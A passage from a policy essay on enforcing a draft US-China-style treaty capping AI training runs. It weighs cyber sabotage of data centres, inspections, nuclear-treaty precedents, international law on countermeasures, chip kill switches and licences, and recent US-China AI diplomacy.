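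After an act of sabotage, the violator can repair the damage. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since there might be no working methods left as each side strengthens its defences. A treaty helps only if the violator has to do something more lasting, such as surrendering chips, but a government that has resisted every earlier demand may resist that one too.

The draft's registration and inspection rules create a different problem, because they would help a possible attacker find targets. Each member must register the location, type, quantity and connections of all its large chip clusters, and update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in known places are easier to disable, but any member will notice that this makes its own chips easier to attack. An accused member can reject individual inspectors, and inspectors may not remove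 storage devices or data from a training site, but they could still remember the location of equipment such as the cooling plant.

The draft also doesn't clearly separate verification from hacking. It counts cyber capabilities among the "national technical means" that members may use for verification, and members promise not to interfere with such means. If a company found Chinese code in its training cluster, it couldn't easily tell whether the code was there to verify compliance or to prepare an attack. Removing verification code might break the treaty, but leaving attack code in place would be foolish. A real treaty would have to specify which kinds of hacking it protects, and most governments would probably protect none.

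A member can also harden its sites against sabotage. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could ban data centres in bunkers or submarines before anyone builds them. Such a ban would be easier to check than a ban on better software security, which every country needs to protect itself from criminals.

### A small state with one cluster

A small state might sign the treaty and later refuse to let inspectors in. If it had one cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would cross the legal limit within three days but would need four years to match Grok 4. Even with algorithms two years more advanced, it would need about five months.

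Other countries have time to start with mild measures. They can stop selling the state chips and spare parts, close its accounts with foreign cloud companies, and freeze its assets. MIRI's governance team argues that a treaty can work without every country joining, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This is plausible for a state that can't make its own chips. If it also buys its transformers and chillers abroad, it can't quickly replace those either.

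The threat of sabotage is also most credible here. The state has no second site to move the run to, its engineers are probably less experienced than a frontier company's, and it can do little to punish the United States and China together. If the two agree on a 30-day deadline, the state has good reason to believe they will act when the deadline passes.

The case gets harder if the state has a powerful protector, if the cluster belongs to an American company, or if the state never signed and so hasn't broken a promise. Under the draft, members could still sabotage a non-signatory's project. They would be enforcing a rule against a state that never accepted it, much as in a standoff, though with far more countries on one side.

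### A great power with many sites

Suppose the United States has a million H100-equivalents split equally among 20 sites, and China believes the sites are being used together for a forbidden training run. The United States denies this and blocks an inspection.

The run could match Grok 4's in about two weeks. If Chinese hackers shut down five of the 20 sites on the first day and the other 15 kept running, the run would take 19 days. To stretch it to two months, the hackers would have to shut down 15 sites and keep them shut, in a country with nuclear weapons and some of the best cyber defences in the world.

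The treaty gives China better evidence of a US training run, but this makes China only slightly more likely to stop it. In the earlier calculation, if the chances of an attack and of its success are each 50%, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% raises the chance that the United States loses the run from 20% to only 24%.

An open withdrawal is just as difficult to handle. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country has to give up its large clusters or make them inoperable under supervision. If the United States gave notice but kept its chips running, it could do 25 times as much computing as Grok 4's training run within those 12 months. Scher and colleagues say that a former member remains subject to attack, but that threat is about as believable against a nuclear power as it was before the treaty.

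A treaty between great powers has to rely mainly on each side preferring it to a renewed race. If the United States broke the treaty, China's best response might be to announce a date on which it would resume its own training. That threat is credible and requires no hacking, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nuclear agreements offer the best evidence of how enforcement works. Scher and colleagues cite several as precedents, but note that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

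After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was defeated and under heavy sanctions, so it was in a weak position to refuse, but it still obstructed the inspectors for years. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The inspectors had left just before the attack, and UN inspectors didn't return for almost four years. In 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which made Iraq's complaints about spies look much more reasonable. An AI treaty could run into similar problems if the countries supplying the inspectors are also the ones most likely to attack.

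In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), using intelligence from its members, demanded a special inspection of North Korean sites that it suspected of hiding evidence about plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It left after a decade of negotiation and a partial freeze, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons. Detection worked quite well, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping North Korea by force.

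Iran's case shows how an agreement can protect a penalty from vetoes, and the limits of that protection. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, a participant could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, so a violator's allies could not use a veto to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025. The sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

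In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for its enriched uranium. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme much more visibly than Stuxnet had, but they left other countries knowing less about what remained.

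An AI treaty could copy the snapback by letting inspections go ahead unless the council votes to stop them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. With the same rule, the United States couldn't block a Chinese request by itself. It could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but that would be an open breach of the treaty. The convention's members seem reluctant to use even a right this strong. None of them requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

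### What international law allows

The UN Charter bans both the use of force and the threat of it. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. The Charter makes exceptions for action that the Security Council authorises and for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

On the usual view, a cyberattack counts as force if its scale and effects resemble those of a physical attack. Corrupting a model probably doesn't count. Wrecking a data centre's electrical equipment might, and bombing the data centre certainly does. The upper steps of MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore threats of force, and a state that makes them in peacetime needs one of the exceptions to the ban on force.

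Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence, arguing that the speed and scale of the danger may require members to act first. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept strikes against a danger that is still developing. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a training run is at least as far from an armed attack as that reactor was. Still, a government that expected the resulting AI to kill everyone would presumably act even if the legality were disputed.

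Sabotage below the level of force can still violate sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its territory. France and many other countries hold that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes damage inside another state. Britain says that sovereignty is not a separate rule that applies to cyber operations. A state also may not coerce another on matters the other is free to decide. AI policy is usually such a matter, but a country that has accepted a treaty limit on training is no longer free to exceed it.

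The best legal argument for sabotage is that it is a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but is permitted as a response to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001:

- The target state must really have broken an obligation. A state that acts on a false alarm is itself responsible for a wrong.
- The aim must be to make the target comply, not to punish it.
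- The injured state must first call on the target to comply. It must normally also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, and its effects reversible as far as possible.
- It must not involve the threat or use of force.
- It must end when the target complies.

A state in a standoff usually fails the first condition, because no general rule of international law forbids training a large model. A treaty creates such a rule for its members. It may also entitle every member to respond to a breach, since breaching a disarmament-style treaty affects all of them.

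| Response to a proven breach | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|
| Locking the violator's checkpoints and releasing them when it complies | Probably, after a warning |
| Deleting every checkpoint | Doubtful, because the violator can't get them back |
| Destroying the cooling plant | Probably not, because many states would call it force |
| Blacking out a city to stop one data centre | No |

Sabotage is thus easier to justify legally if it does little lasting harm, but a state that threatens sabotage needs it to cause a long delay. The sabotage that is easiest to justify would barely delay a violator that had a spare copy of its checkpoints.

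#### Consent in advance

A treaty can make some otherwise unlawful acts lawful, because a state can't complain about something it has validly agreed to. Members could agree to surprise inspections, to remote shutdown of their chips, and probably to specified cyber operations against specified equipment if they are found to have breached the treaty.

It is less clear whether a state can agree years ahead to let others bomb it. The African Union's founding treaty, which lets the union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, suggests that states can consent to some force in advance. But many lawyers argue that the state must still consent when the troops arrive. Obligations under the UN Charter also override other treaties, so UN members can't agree among themselves to create a new exception to the ban on force.

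The draft permits members to act against countries outside the treaty, but this gives them no legal right to do so, because members can't consent on behalf of other states. Under the law of treaties, a state's signature is void if it signed only because a rival unlawfully threatened it with force. So if a state used MAIM to frighten a rival into accepting inspections, the rival's agreement could be void.

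### Building the switch in

The parties could install ways to stop each other's data centres instead of hacking them. Scher and colleagues describe three versions of this outside their main text. American and Chinese officials could put kill switches in each other's clusters. Chips could need a licence that several countries must keep renewing. Or the parties could keep important clusters in third countries, much like the escrow that Patell and Guest propose.

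A kill switch stops the chips when a signal arrives, so a violator can try to block the signal by cutting the network cable. With a licence, the chips stop unless a renewal arrives. Shorter licences limit how much a violator can do after expelling inspectors. With a million chips, it could complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's under monthly licences, but only about half of one under weekly licences.

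| Tool | How soon it works | How a violator gets round it | If the accusation was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | Unpredictable | It repairs the damage and closes the way in | The damage may be permanent |
| Agreed shut-off | Hours to weeks | It disables the mechanism in its own chips | Members switch the chips back on |
| Sanctions | Often years | It trades with other countries | Members lift them |
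| Chip denial | Once old chips are too few or too slow | It smuggles chips or makes its own | Members resume sales |

An agreed mechanism avoids most of the problems with exploits. The target has consented to it, both sides know it exists and can test it in public, and routine software updates are not supposed to remove it. It also leaves the model and equipment intact, so a member that complies can resume permitted work the same day.

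The mechanism is vulnerable because the violator has the chips. A government with good engineers and a few months might remove it, and Scher and colleagues consider the security features of today's chips too limited to replace on-site inspectors. A switch is also a tempting target. Criminals who learned to trigger it, or a state that used it at the start of a war, could stop hospitals' computing along with AI training. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing something similar. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and the company replied that its products had no kill switches or back doors.

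Sanctions and chip denial are slower than sabotage, but governments know how to use them and can adjust them by degrees. Chip denial is a weaker penalty against China, which has less to fear from it because the United States has already cut off most of its access to American chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence but was ordering few, as it tried to build its own supply. Restoring access as a reward for accepting inspections might work better, although the extra chips would make a later breach more dangerous.

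### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

Diplomats haven't come close to negotiating such a treaty. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans kept chip export controls, their most obvious source of leverage, out of the discussion.

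Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House statement, quoted alongside the Chinese one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words but called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military communications might be more useful than the AI channel if a data centre failed during a dispute.

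Before the US-China talks in November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

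Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrict how either country trains a model. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

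Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty that develops in stages. Leaders first issue joint declarations, then open secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The United States and China have made a declaration about military AI and agreed to open a channel, but they haven't agreed to announce training runs. Advance notice would be a modest next step that needs no inspectors, and it would give each side a reason to ask about a large run the other hadn't mentioned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
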